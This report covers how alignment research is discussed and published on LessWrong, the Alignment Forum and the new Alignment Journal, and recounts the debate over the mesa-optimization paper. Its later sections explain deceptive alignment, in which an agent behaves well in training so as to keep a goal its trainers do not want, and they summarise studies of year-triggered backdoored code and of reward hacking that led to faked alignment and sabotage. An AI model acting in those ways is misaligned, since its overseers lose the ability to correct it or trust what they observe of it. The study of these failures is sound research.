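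In 2023 the LessWrong team gave every user a similar tool. *Announcing Dialogues* (2023) describes a page where a few invited people write to each other and can see each other's words as they type. Each can begin a reply before the other has finished, so the exchange regains some of the pace of a conversation with interruptions without anyone being cut off. They can publish after three or four substantial turns and continue afterwards. When planning the feature, the team wanted to stop readers from voting on individual contributions so that the exchange would not become a popularity contest. Four years earlier, Dai had suggested much the same kind of live discussion, which people would later post and vote on as a whole.

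Dialogues addressed several complaints about comments. Replies could be fast, participants had only one reader to satisfy, and the result was public. Finding a partner was harder. Habryka offered to set aside five to ten hours for a good dialogue, but mainly with people who had written highly rated posts or done something else Habryka had heard of. That is a sensible way to spend limited time, but it does little to help an unknown newcomer find a partner.

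The team next built a matching tool, which *New LessWrong feature* (2023) compares to hallway conversations between conference talks. Users ticked the names of people they would like to talk to, and two users learned of each other's interest only if each had ticked the other's name. To help users choose, the page showed whose writing they had voted for most, how often they agreed with those people, and what topics each one commented on.

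The comments under the announcement suggest why this was not enough. Two users said they would gladly talk to almost anyone who had a topic in mind, but had no topic of their own and so didn't want to tick a box. One complained that the tool's notices didn't say who was interested or why. Another pointed out that people in distant time zones would struggle to find an hour when both were awake, which matters a great deal if live replies are the main advantage. One user would never write to any of their suggested partners, who were all much more knowledgeable, for fear of distracting them from useful research.

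It is hard to tell how many people used Dialogues, but the available evidence suggests modest use. The team had run about ten when it announced the feature. Soon afterwards, the host of *Online Dialogues Party* gathered 10 to 15 people in one room, and they published six. The online party, in November 2023, was for everyone who couldn't attend. Meeting in person evidently helped people find partners and start writing, even though the tool worked at any distance. The EA Forum adopted the format, also in November 2023, and *Introducing Dialogues Donation Debate Week* included a sample dialogue in which two staff members recreated an earlier discussion.

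Only 20% of respondents to LessWrong's 2023 survey said they knew how to make a dialogue, even though the team had heavily promoted dialogues. That figure comes second-hand from a prediction market question, *In the 2024 LessWrong survey, what percentage of respondents will know how to make a dialogue?*. Presumably fewer had ever written one.

Short-form posts are a simpler remedy. Readers expect less polish, and nobody has to find a partner or agree on a time. Habryka started *Habryka's Shortform Feed* to write more, ideally every day. Serious arguments can take place there too. Ngo, who posts as ricraz, used *ricraz's Shortform* to object that advocates of shard theory, an account of how learning systems come to have values, were neglecting its most interesting question. Another user replied with a milder view and pointed to a similar criticism they had made elsewhere. Short-form posts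 are easier to write, but replies may still take a day or never come.

The Inkhaven residency tried to make writing easier in another way, by giving writers company and a reason to publish. But a researcher who couldn't travel still had to wait for someone to reply.

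## How posts are admitted, ranked and reviewed

Before anyone can reply to a post, moderators have to let it onto the site and the right readers have to notice it. Both steps are harder for a writer nobody in the field knows.

### From a first post to membership

LessWrong administrators check a post before it goes live if its author has never posted or commented there. They list the posts they reject on a public page. Once they accept a post, other users can vote and comment on it immediately. Highly rated posts stay in view longer, and users with a lot of karma cast stronger votes.

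Any member of the Alignment Forum can promote the post there, and so can the administrators. Until August 2021 the student would mostly have had to wait for one of them to notice it. Then the team let non-members submit work to the Alignment Forum directly. The team promised in *Welcome & FAQ!* to decide on each submission within three days and to give at least a one-sentence reason for a rejection. Meanwhile the post appears on LessWrong, where the student can edit it. If several Alignment Forum members are discussing it, the administrators take that as a sign that it belongs on the Alignment Forum.

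The student's subject would help a post's reception. In the beta survey, the 34 early users also rated from 1 to 5 how often they wanted to see various kinds of post. New theoretical research on alignment scored 4.4, the highest of any category. Clearer explanations of older research, which a newcomer might find easier to write, scored 3.7. Typical forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive scored 2.2.

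After a post is promoted, the student can answer comments on it at the Alignment Forum but still can't post there freely. Only members can, and in 2021 there were about 50 to 100 of them, a number the team expected to grow slowly. The team watches for people whose LessWrong posts and comments are repeatedly promoted, and is likely to offer membership only once several existing members are excited about someone's work. Working on alignment professionally is not enough, "even if you are doing really great work". The team is this selective because every member can promote other people's posts, so the other members have to trust them as a curator.

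### Two karma scores and the complaint about two classes

LessWrong and the Alignment Forum keep separate karma. On LessWrong, a member has a main karma score that combines votes from both sites and a second score for the Alignment Forum alone. The Alignment Forum shows only its own karma. A post can therefore be very popular with LessWrong's general readers without ranking highly among alignment researchers.

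One commenter complained that this arrangement divides users into two classes, with members marked as "the officially approved experts" through such things as a special score, a badge with the Greek letter omega and an application process. The commenter argued that people find it hard not to care about these markers and may start writing to earn the badge. The commenter also looked through the list of members and thought it represented Shah's "viewpoint X" much better than it represented the field. If so, newcomers would learn that they could gain status by adopting one group's assumptions.

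The immediate reply was a request to rephrase the concern. The closest thing to an answer is the team's general case for a high bar, in *Welcome & FAQ!* and the discussion below it. The team wanted researchers to be able to trust that everything on the Alignment Forum would interest them, even if that meant leaving out some good work. Non-members could still discuss everything on the Forum through LessWrong. In a later discussion of publishing, another commenter thought invitation-only membership was a great advantage because readers could trust that the votes came from real and well-informed people.

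That explains why a filter is useful, but it doesn't address the worry about who operates it. If existing members choose which posts to promote, then look for new members among the people who wrote them, the membership could keep the same outlook for years without anyone intending it. The review queue helps a little, since an author no longer needs a member to act first. A count of accepted submissions from people with no connection to any member would be better evidence, but the team doesn't appear to have published one.

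### Whether readers can replace referees

Dai had defended this kind of filtering in 2017, in *Online discussion is better than pre publication peer review*. Some academics had told Dai that peer review, despite its flaws, saved them the time they would otherwise spend reading cranks and people repeating already refuted ideas. Dai replied that cranks were easy to spot on a forum. Dai could judge posts on familiar subjects directly, and looked at the votes and comments first when the subject was unfamiliar.

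Dai mainly argued that every specialist can see all the unfiltered work in a field, and only one of them has to recognise a promising post and draw attention to it. A journal editor sends a paper to only two or three people, who may all miss the point. Dai added that people who comment in public face personal consequences for careless criticism, while anonymous referees don't. That applies less to votes, since LessWrong doesn't show who cast them.

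Promotion works much as Dai described, because one member is enough. Suppose there are 50 members, and each has a 1% chance of opening the Warsaw student's post and deciding to promote it. If they act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

If the author is well known and each member's chance is 10%, the same calculation gives more than 99%. These numbers are invented, but they show that Dai's argument depends on how many specialists look. Members also don't act independently, because they see the same votes, so they may all miss a post that falls in the ranking in its first few hours.

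Several commenters on Dai's post raised similar objections. One said that filtering out cranks took so much effort that academics had given up on open discussion, and reported having given up the filtering on LessWrong too. Dai granted that it might be too much for someone who also had an academic career, but suggested reading only posts that were already highly upvoted or that trusted people had praised. This would save time, though busy experts would not see an unknown author's post until someone else had recommended it.

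Another commenter had published an article in which two anonymous reviewers found important flaws. The journal had made them look for flaws and write a couple of pages each. The commenter thought the same two people would probably have ignored the article if it had just been put online. This seems to me the most serious objection for conceptual work, where an author can't run an experiment to find the mistake.

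Writers on academic publishing have made similar points. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn't ready for prime time* (2016) describes a deliberately simplified experiment in which the accuracy of people's solutions rose from 39% to 78% after review. The blog's statisticians worried that, without journals, popularity and Twitter followers would determine what people read. They admitted that famous journals are also biased towards famous names, but said an unknown author can still get a paper in.

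The Scholarly Kitchen's *The problems with calling comments post publication peer review* (2012) describes an early attempt at online comments by the medical journal *Pediatrics*, which began publishing electronic letters in 1998 under the name "post-publication peer-review". In one letter, a grocery store clerk corrected the statistics in a paper. The person who had launched the scheme later concluded that the journal had acquired good online letters, but not really peer review. Open comment had brought in a correction from someone no editor would have chosen as a referee, but nobody had asked the clerk to check that paper, and nobody was responsible for checking the others.

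Commenters under Dai's post disagreed partly about motivation. One found it very discouraging to post an idea and get no response, and thought publications and citations could attract capable people who want recognition. Dai admitted to being motivated by status too, but feared importing academia's bad incentives. It is easier to count papers than to find out whether they led to anything useful, so a community that rewards publication will probably end up rewarding quantity.

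### The yearly review

LessWrong's yearly review is a partial remedy for posts that nobody examined closely when they were published. The team began it in November 2019, starting with posts from 2018. Users nominate posts more than a year old, write reviews of the nominated ones, and then vote on them. The first review used quadratic voting, in which each voter had a limited number of points and each extra vote for the same post used more points than the last. Supporting one post very strongly therefore meant giving up many weaker votes for others.

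The delay lets reviewers ask questions that a journal's referees can't, such as whether anyone used an idea, whether the author still believes it, and how later work affected the argument. Users reviewed the sequence on mesa-optimization this way, after its account of how a trained system could develop goals of its own had spread through the field. The main weakness is that someone has to remember a post to nominate it, so the review is better at correcting famous posts than at drawing attention to neglected ones.

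| | Votes and comments | Yearly review | Typical journal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours or days after posting | One to two years after posting | Often months before publication |
| Anonymity | Comments under a public account name, secret votes | Reviews under a public account name, secret votes | Referees usually anonymous |
| Expertise | Whoever turns up | Users who remember the post and choose to review it | Referees chosen by an editor |
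| Power to reject | Can make a post hard to find | Can keep a post off the list of the year's best | Can refuse to publish |

A serious objection in a yearly review can change what later readers think of a post, and the author can revise the post in response. Nobody can require the author to answer, though, whereas a journal editor can refuse to publish a paper until its author responds to objections.

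### Machine-written submissions

Moderators' power to reject became much more important in 2025. One LessWrong moderator reported that 10 to 20 new users a day were posting about discovering an "emergent, recursive process" while talking to a chatbot, generally in text that looked machine-written. A colleague's table showed an average closer to eight a day in the latest month, up from less than one in the past, excluding about 80 comments. The first moderator was puzzled by the lower figure, because the team was dealing with about 30 new users each morning and seemed to be rejecting more than half of them for AI-written text. The two may have counted different groups, but both saw a large increase.

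The moderator suspected that chatbots were sending people to LessWrong. A reader spent 20 minutes checking this with several, including Grok, ChatGPT and Claude, and each one suggested LessWrong as a place to post. ChatGPT also suggested the Alignment Forum. The test was very informal, and the reader had mentioned LessWrong before on one of the accounts, though other checks used fresh sessions. The advice isn't unreasonable, since the LessWrong team itself gave it to people with no contacts in the field.

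By early 2026 there were fewer of these awakening stories and more posts that were hard to judge. A typical author had spent months running experiments on language models with a chatbot's help, and said they were not an expert but had tried in good faith to check the results. The posts sounded plausible at a glance, but usually didn't explain why the experiment should be interesting. The team disagreed about whether the work in a couple of them was genuine. These authors closely resemble the talented outsiders the founders hoped to attract.

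One commenter pointed out that LessWrong had long accepted weaker posts from students because the students learned from the feedback, but AI-written posts might soon reach the same standard without anyone learning anything. They suggested a much higher bar for the main site and a separate channel for students. Another asked why the team would welcome a heavily AI-assisted post by a junior researcher in MATS, a mentoring programme for people entering the field, but not a similar post by an outsider. If moderators can no longer tell from the writing how much thought went into it, they may give more weight to who an author knows or where the author trained, which would make the forum less useful to people far from a hub.

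The commenter who mentioned MATS had Claude rewrite the same comment, and thought the result was more concise and would have taken a tenth of the time to write. Other users found it emptier than the original. On rereading it, the commenter agreed and admitted accepting it without the scrutiny they normally gave their own writing. They now thought heavy AI use was an acceptable sign of low quality, at least for the time being.

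The team had adopted its first detailed rules in March 2025. *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* barred first-time writers from including any AI-written text. Established users could include it if they added significant value, vouched for everything, spent at least one minute on every 50 words and avoided the typical style of an AI assistant. As an exception, an AI agent could post without a human partner if it had little-known information and had carefully concluded that publishing it would substantially improve humanity's prospects.

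In *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026), the LessWrong team admitted that its style requirement had amounted to a ban on AI writing, which it had enforced fairly consistently on new users but "very inconsistently" on existing ones. Under the new policy, users must put AI-written text in a labelled block that names the model. The same applies to text that a person wrote and an AI substantially revised, or the reverse. Light editing and using AI to research an argument don't require a label. An automatic detector now rejects posts that score above a threshold, whether the user is new or established, and the team has lowered that threshold.

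The team's main reason was that readers treat a post as testimony. If someone asks why an author is so confident of a claim, the author should not have to reply that an AI wrote the sentence. This matters a great deal for conceptual work because the exchange test depends on authors being able to explain and defend their posts. One moderator was more concerned that publishing a sentence implies the author found it worth a reader's time.

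Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that the policy seemed to cover several of his popular posts. He often dictates a rough draft, has Google's Gemini turn it into prose using samples of his past writing, and then edits the result. He would rather have broken the rule or published elsewhere than label those posts as AI-written. Moderators replied that the posts were fine and that the detector had scored them all zero. But the moderators would not let authors decide whether they stood behind an AI's wording, because even users with high karma too often got this wrong. An author who is unsure can ask the team before publishing.

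Nanda got a ruling in the thread. A newcomer whose post the detector rejects by mistake lacks Nanda's reputation and may not know they can ask. Some people also rely on AI to make themselves understood. Under the 2025 policy, one user compared two of their comments in the same discussion. The one written with Claude's help had 13 upvotes, and the one written alone had one.

### ILIAD and the Alignment Journal

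While LessWrong's moderators tightened entry, other researchers built the formal venues that the Alignment Forum's founders had passed over in 2018. ILIAD is a series of conferences on mathematical approaches to alignment, run by an organisation of the same name. For the proceedings of ODYSSEY, its 2025 conference, the organisers offered reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one, and $100 more for writing a public summary of the discussion. They estimated the cost at about $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to respond after the conference ended. Authors and reviewers rarely quarrelled over the summaries, although the organisers had expected them to.

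That trial shaped the Alignment Journal, which the organisers announced in early 2026. In *An alignment journal features and policies*, they praised online forums for their speed and for the close scrutiny that a few papers receive. But they called the feedback "extremely uneven and illegible", with little deep expert review of any but the most popular work. Universities also give researchers no credit for reviewing a forum post. Much conceptual alignment work fits the priority set out in the journal's announcement: work that needs more rigorous assessment than a blog post gets, but that machine-learning conferences are unlikely to accept because it doesn't improve scores on a standard benchmark.

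The journal pays reviewers so that someone is responsible for reading each paper carefully. Under one proposed scale, the payment in dollars for reviewing a paper of *p* pages would be

*m*(100 + 20*p*) + 100*w* + *s*

Here *m* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 for an ordinary one, *w* is the number of weeks the reviewer finishes ahead of a four-week deadline, and *s* is 300 if the reviewer also writes the public summary and 0 otherwise. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. An excellent one, delivered two weeks early with the summary, would earn $1,500.

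The organisers also planned to borrow from forums. They would announce submissions publicly and let any researcher volunteer to review one, though editors would check the volunteer's expertise. Reviewers would be anonymous while they discussed a paper with its authors, and the journal would normally name them once it accepted the paper. Readers would get a summary of the discussion instead of the kind of long transcript that makes old comment threads hard to use. Unlike LessWrong, the journal would let authors and reviewers use AI freely if they took responsibility for the result. A paid referee can check a proof whoever wrote it, but LessWrong's readers also want to know what the author thinks.

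The journal won't suit everything that people post on the forum. In *The alignment journal organization personnel and scope*, its organisers welcomed conceptual arguments "precise enough to be wrong", refutations, and failed attempts to formalise an idea. They planned to reject research agendas and position essays without a strong technical or conceptual contribution. Submissions must already be on a recognised preprint server. In the comments under *An alignment journal coming soon*, one person argued that most of the key questions about alignment are philosophical and asked whether the journal would take very speculative philosophy. The organisers had not decided, and asked for examples of suitable papers. The commenter mentioned some exploratory work of the kind they hoped to see but conceded that it probably couldn't go in a journal, so such work will presumably stay on the forum.

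The journal has started more slowly than its organisers hoped. They had given April 2026 as the earliest date for submissions, and wanted eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. They began inviting selected authors around September, and on 22 October MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced in *The Alignment Journal* (2026) that anyone could submit. By then the journal had eight senior editors and an advisory board that included Christiano and Krakovna. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund paid for the first year, with extra money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also supports LessWrong. In late October the journal's website listed four papers under review, for which the editors had found three of the nine reviewers needed.

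## Mesa-optimization: begun at a workshop, argued over online

Years before the Alignment Journal opened, five researchers published their conceptual work on mesa-optimization in two forms within a week, as a sequence on the Alignment Forum and as a formal paper. Mesa-optimization happens when training produces an AI system that itself searches for ways to reach some goal, which may not be the goal its developers intended.

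### A goal that nobody chose

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective explicitly represented inside the system. The definition depends on how a system works, not what it achieves. A bottle cap is very good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching.

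Training a neural network is also a search. An algorithm, called the base optimizer, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the network to improve its score on some task. That score is called the base objective. The finished network is often not an optimizer itself. For example, a network that labels photographs generally just turns an image into a label.

Some networks might be optimizers, though. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, gave a simple example in the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of new research. Suppose someone searches through computer programs for one that plays noughts and crosses well. They may first find programs that follow rules of thumb, such as taking the centre square. Eventually they may find one that works through the possible moves and replies before choosing, and that program is itself an optimizer. If training produced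 a neural network that worked this way, the network would be a mesa-optimizer, and whatever it searched for would be its mesa-objective. "Mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta", because the mesa-optimizer sits one level below the training algorithm.

The mesa-objective is whatever goal led to good scores during training, and nobody writes it down. Developers therefore have to choose a base objective that matches what they want, which is called outer alignment, and get the mesa-objective to match that base objective, which is called inner alignment. Evolution offers a rough analogy. Natural selection favoured organisms that spread their genes, but it produced humans, who make plans of their own and sometimes decide not to have children.

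Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the inner problem with an agent that learns to find doors in mazes. In every training maze the doors happen to be red. The base objective gives 1 point for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, but the agent might instead learn an objective that gives 1 point for reaching anything red.

| What the agent reaches | Points for "reach a door" | Points for "reach something red" |
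|---|---|---|
| A red door, as in training | 1 | 1 |
| A blue door, in a new maze | 1 | 0 |
| A red object that isn't a door, in a new maze | 0 | 1 |

During training the two objectives always give the same score, so the training algorithm doesn't favor either. Developers find out which one the agent learned only when they put it in a maze with blue doors and stray red objects. If it goes to the door, it is robustly aligned, but if it goes to the red object, it was only pseudo-aligned, meaning that its goal matched the base objective only on the training data. An agent could also just get lost, but that would usually be less worrying, because a pseudo-aligned agent is still good at mazes and uses that skill to pursue a goal nobody intended.

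Deceptive alignment is a more extreme case. Suppose the red-seeking agent can work out that it is in training and that the algorithm will change its goal if it ignores a door. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that it has ten training mazes left, each with a blue door and a red object, and will then run through a thousand mazes with nobody correcting it. If it takes the first red object, it gets one and then loses its goal. If it goes to the door in all ten training mazes and to red objects after that, it gets a thousand. It therefore behaves perfectly until training ends, so the developers can learn very little from a perfect training record.

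The calculation works only if the agent cares about red objects in future mazes, after the algorithm has altered its network several more times. An agent that cared only about the current maze would take the red object at once. One later reviewer on the forum thought the paper never clearly explained why a system would acquire such a long-term goal, and considered this its weakest argument.

Discouraging mesa-optimization can also backfire. Let *p* be the chance that training produces a mesa-optimizer, and *q* the chance that, if it does, the mesa-optimizer has the wrong goal. The chance of getting a misaligned one is then *pq*. In the newsletter, Shah identified a general pattern in the paper: whatever pushes training towards rules of thumb lowers *p* but raises *q*, because the same pressure favours a crude stand-in for the goal. If *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.3 while *q* rises from 0.4 to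 0.8, *pq* rises from 0.20 to 0.24. These numbers are invented too, and with others the risk could fall.

### From a mailing list to a summer programme

The idea is much older than the term "mesa-optimization". On 31 December 2003, Wei Dai made a similar argument from evolution in a new thread on the SL4 mailing list, titled "'friendly' humans?", but hardly anyone noticed. In *My 2003 Post on the Evolutionary Argument for AI Misalignment*, Dai later admitted to having forgotten it too, and thought MIRI had probably reinvented the idea around 2016. Dai remembered hearing people discuss inner and outer alignment at a MIRI workshop on a mostly unrelated subject, and thinking that this was new.

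This is awkward for anyone who hopes a written archive will preserve ideas. Dai had the idea at a distance and published it where the small community interested in the subject could read it, yet it took conversation at a workshop to bring him back to it.

According to LessWrong's wiki, Yudkowsky wrote about "optimization daemons" on Arbital, a website for explanatory articles, probably in 2016. Jessica Taylor, then a MIRI researcher, followed with two posts on daemons in 2017. A later reviewer of the paper knew of only two earlier written treatments: the Arbital page, which the reviewer called short and hard to discover, and a post by Paul Christiano about Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, where the problem takes a somewhat different form. Several people in the field had been discussing the worry, but someone who knew none of them would have had trouble learning about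 it.

In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*, Evan Hubinger recalled hearing people talk about optimization daemons at the MIRI Summer Fellows Program, a research programme held in the San Francisco Bay Area in the summer of 2018. Hubinger, then an undergraduate at Harvey Mudd College in southern California, decided to look into the problem with several other participants, and the paper came out of that work. An interviewer on another podcast, The Inside View, remembered being at a conference with Vladimir Mikulik, one of the co-authors, just after the programme, when the group was already writing.

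The programme's participants also had all of 10 July 2018, the day the LessWrong team announced the beta version of the Alignment Forum, to write posts for the forum about ideas they had been considering. *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019) lists the 28 resulting posts. Together they have drawn 203 comments, and the median post has five, compared with four for LessWrong as a whole. Scott Garrabrant's post on when to use Bayesian probability has the highest score, and Abram Demski's post on the foundations of decision theory has the most comments. Two posts have no comments.

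Four of the paper's five authors have posts on the list, but none of those posts announced mesa-optimization. Hubinger wrote about type theory, a branch of logic used in programming languages. Joar Skalse argued that two agents with the same source code can optimize different things. Mikulik's post came closest, since it tried to clarify Christiano's argument about Solomonoff induction. Alex Mennen, who had also published a post that day, was among those who debated it with Mikulik in the comments. So at least some of this early online discussion was between people who had just been at the same event.

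The writing day shows that a gathering can quickly fill a new website, much as the Inkhaven residency did seven years later. But the most important idea did not become public for almost eleven more months, while the researchers behind it turned it into a paper. MIRI's programme held another writing day in 2019.

### The thread under the introduction

Hubinger and colleagues began posting the sequence on 31 May 2019, with one post for each section of the paper. They submitted the paper to a preprint server on 5 June, and MIRI's *New paper* (2019) announced it two days later. The introductory post drew the best-documented argument about the new terms.

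Tom Everitt, a research scientist at DeepMind, found the distinction between the base objective and the learned objective convincing, but he doubted that another distinction mattered. Hubinger and colleagues had separated the mesa-objective, which a system actually uses in its search, from the behavioural objective, which it appears to pursue. Everitt cited the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we can usefully treat many things as if they had goals. Treating a tree as if it wants sunlight helps us predict what it will do, whether or not any search happens inside it.

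Everitt anticipated the reply that knowing the real goal helps more when the system meets something new. A game-playing network that only estimates how many points each move will lead to may keep seeking points in unfamiliar positions, as long as its estimates stay accurate. A system that does plan may have learned a picture of the world that is wrong outside its training data, and it would then behave in ways that couldn't be predicted from its internal goal. Everitt expected most of the later analysis to hold without the distinction, and thought there might be more reason to worry, because systems that don't search could also have dangerous apparent goals.

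Mikulik replied for the authors in a comment also listed on the page *All of Vlad Mikulik's Comments + Replies*. He began by saying he wasn't convinced his own rebuttal was correct. He argued that any description of a system as an agent with a goal will break down somewhere, and that knowing how the system evaluates its options at least shows where. If its picture of the world is wrong, its goal will stop predicting its behaviour, so the internal view would lead one to expect Everitt's counterexample. Someone who has only watched the behaviour doesn't know what produced it, so can't predict when it will change.

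Mikulik also questioned the example, because the game-playing network picks the move with the highest estimate, which is arguably a rudimentary search. Everitt agreed that a different kind of agent would have been a better choice, and that starting with more assumptions can make a question more concrete. He still recommended reading Dennett, and suggested chapter 4 of the book, which Mikulik already owned. They ended by discussing whether Everitt's diagrams of AI systems' incentives could make the paper's third section more precise.

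They didn't settle the question, but they narrowed their disagreement roughly to whether it is worth assuming facts about a system's internals before anyone can observe them.

Another commenter objected to one phrase in the introduction, which had said that, "more formally", the behavioural objective was the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover. Inverse reinforcement learning means working out from an agent's behaviour what rewards it seems to be after. The commenter didn't know what a perfect version would be, whether it would assume that the agent never makes mistakes, or how it would choose between two reward functions that fit the training data equally well. They were picky about this because similar false precision about utility functions had once confused them for half a year.

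The question about ties matters because "reach a door" and "reach something red" are tied in exactly this way in the training mazes, so someone watching the agent there couldn't tell which it was pursuing. Mikulik answered that the commenter was completely right and that the authors hadn't meant to include the phrase. It no longer appears in the post or the paper.

Other comments raised smaller points about terminology. One reader thought a mesa-optimizer was a small agent that emerges inside a network, and learned that the term refers to the whole trained network. Someone pointed out that "meta" and "mesa" aren't Greek for "above" and "below", and the post now translates them as "after" and "within". A reader from outside the field asked for a short name for what the programmers want. Commenters suggested a few, such as "designer's objective".

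The question of whether humans are a central example of optimizers under the definition was more troublesome. Mikulik thought the answer depended on how AI developed. If progress came mainly from larger models and more computing power, AI systems would probably represent their goals about as explicitly as humans do. If it came from carefully engineered designs with a separate part for each job, their goals would be more explicit. The definition requires an explicit objective, so in the first scenario it might not fit the systems that companies went on to build.

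### Whether search is the right word

Matthew Barnett took up that problem in a post in December 2019. Barnett argued that humans, supposedly the standard example of mesa-optimizers, don't meet the definition, because most of what people do involves no explicit search. The definition also leaves out some clear failures of inner alignment. Barnett had earlier proposed a simple test environment where an agent earns rewards by opening chests with keys. Suppose training teaches a small network to walk along the wall until it sees a key, then go to it. The network isn't searching through plans, but in a new maze it may still collect keys it doesn't need.

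Barnett preferred the term "malign generalization", which he credited to Hjalmar Wijk, for cases where a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but does something so bad that its developers would rather it had failed completely. The wording matters in practice because researchers who believe that every dangerous network contains an explicit objective may put their effort into tools for reading it out, and those tools will work poorly if it isn't there.

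A commenter asked for a realistic example of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett conceded that the post hadn't argued this point well enough and put the chance of writing a follow-up with detailed examples at about 50%.

Mikulik accepted much of the criticism. He was happy to drop the claim that search is the best description of such agents, but wanted to keep the claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the ones its developers trained it on. Shah then set out three levels of worry, from broadest to narrowest: a system that generalises badly in some arbitrary way; one that behaves as if it had the wrong goal, however it works inside; and one that contains an explicit search algorithm, a model of the world and a utility function. Shah thought most readers of the paper came away worrying about the narrowest case, and wanted them to test their solutions against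 the middle one. Mikulik replied that they basically agreed, and that he usually meant the middle case when he used the word "mesa-optimiser", although that was strictly incorrect.

More than a year after writing a shorter post on the same ideas, Mikulik had become increasingly convinced that choosing "mesa-optimisation" as the paper's main new term was a mistake. If he could choose again, he would probably pick "learned goal-directedness", though he admitted it was a mouthful.

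When Mikulik asked Hubinger which meaning he intended, Hubinger said he definitely meant a system that mechanically carries out a search. He thought humans probably counted but weren't a central case. He defended this definition in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast hosted by the alignment researcher Daniel Filan. Filan pointed out that training mostly selects networks for their behaviour and researchers could say very little about what went on inside them, so behaviour might be easier to predict. Hubinger replied that behaviour in training can't distinguish a network whose goal is the end of the maze from one whose goal is the green arrow placed there. Which one training produces, he argued, depends on what kinds of internal mechanism it favours, for example simpler ones. Researchers therefore have to say what an optimizer looks like inside to estimate the chance of getting one.

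This is a good reason to study search, but it doesn't show that powerful networks will search, which is what Shah disputed. Shah had nominated the sequence for LessWrong's yearly review with some reluctance, because it had started a public conversation where there had been almost none. But Shah also thought that it took too narrow a view of inner alignment, had caused significant confusion about what counted as mesa-optimization, and tended to steer people towards worse research topics. When Hubinger asked for details, Shah answered that the paper seemed to assume that a large network, however messy, is at its core something like a computer program, which Shah thought was false of both networks and human minds. Shah also felt that people dismissed useful work by asking "but what about mesa-optimization?", but had no concrete examples and admitted to possibly having imagined this.

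Shah's own view seems to have changed during 2019. In the June newsletter, Shah called mesa-optimizers quite likely if anyone built human-level AI, and described a misaligned one as Shah's greatest worry about existential risk. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah put the probability that human-level AI would be a mesa-optimizer at about 70%, if it arrived within two decades and came from essentially current techniques. By the time of Barnett's post, Shah thought it very unlikely that most powerful systems would be optimizers as the paper defined them. Part of the change may be in how Shah used the word "optimizer" rather than in what Shah expected to happen.

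### What experiments have added

The paper reported no experiments, and Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers. Researchers have since tested parts of its argument.

Pseudo-alignment was the easiest piece to confirm. In a 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents in Barnett's environment with many chests and few keys. When they reversed the proportions, the agents kept collecting keys they couldn't use. This supports the broader claim that Mikulik wanted to keep. It isn't evidence for or against search, since a simple habit of approaching keys would produce the same behavior.

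After moving to the AI company Anthropic, Hubinger worked on deceptive alignment. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, he described *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper in which he and colleagues deliberately built a deceptive model. They trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Some of the models also learned to reason privately about fooling their trainers. The team then applied standard safety training, using only 2023 prompts. The bad behaviour survived in the largest models, and reasoning about deception made it harder to remove. The training easily removed it from the smallest models, especially those that reasoned about deception.

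So deception can survive training once it exists. As Hubinger acknowledged, the study wasn't designed to find out how likely deception is to arise. He also suspected that the model was partly following an instruction to reason deceptively, which is quite different from arriving at the strategy because of a goal of its own.

A 2025 study from Anthropic, led by Monte MacDiarmid, addressed that question more directly. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that rewarded cheating. It learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, pretend to be aligned and attempt sabotage, none of which they had trained it to do. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in chat conversations but not in longer tasks where it worked as an agent. This is the pattern of pseudo-alignment, in which a model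 behaves well in situations like those in training and badly elsewhere. The study still doesn't show whether the model holds one stable goal.

Evidence of learned search comes mainly from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. In the 2019 thread, one commenter pointed to a DeepMind agent that played better when its network had extra time to process the opening position, and suggested that it might be a mesa-optimizer. In 2025 Thomas Bush and colleagues looked inside an agent of this kind that had learned Sokoban without a built-in planner. They found that it formed plans internally, and that altering those plans changed its moves. Its method strongly resembled a search forwards from the boxes and backwards from their targets. This supports Hubinger's view that training can produce search without anyone intending it. It does not settle whether large language models contain an explicit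 objective in the paper's sense, and Shah's doubts were mostly about systems like those.

### How the case does on the four tests

The origin of the work supports the case for the hub, although LessWrong helped bring Hubinger there. He read Yudkowsky's early sequences around the end of high school and the start of college, later ran his college's effective altruism club, and met MIRI staff at a conference. They offered him a programming internship, and he attended the summer programme while he was there. The forum helped to interest him in the subject, but he found his collaborators and his problem in person. The group then polished the work in private. The acknowledgements list 14 people who gave feedback on drafts, including Christiano, Demski and Shah, so the sequence's most persistent public critic had seen it before publication. Nobody seems to have recorded how much of the writing the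 group did in person, and some of it may well have been remote.

Some of the exchanges were good. Everitt and Mikulik answered each other through five turns, and Mikulik and Shah agreed on the middle level of worry. But attention dropped quickly after the opening posts. On the Alignment Forum, the first two posts in the sequence have 33 and 35 comments, and the other three have six, six and four. These counts exclude replies that appeared only on LessWrong. One of the posts with six comments is about deceptive alignment, which its authors thought might be among the largest obstacles to safe AI. Under a response by Demski, Mikulik apologised that academic pressures left him no time to engage as deeply as he would have liked. Part of the argument also still happened elsewhere. Barnett wrote his post right after a conversation with Shah, who disclosed this in the newsletter and warned readers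 not to treat the two of them as independent voices.

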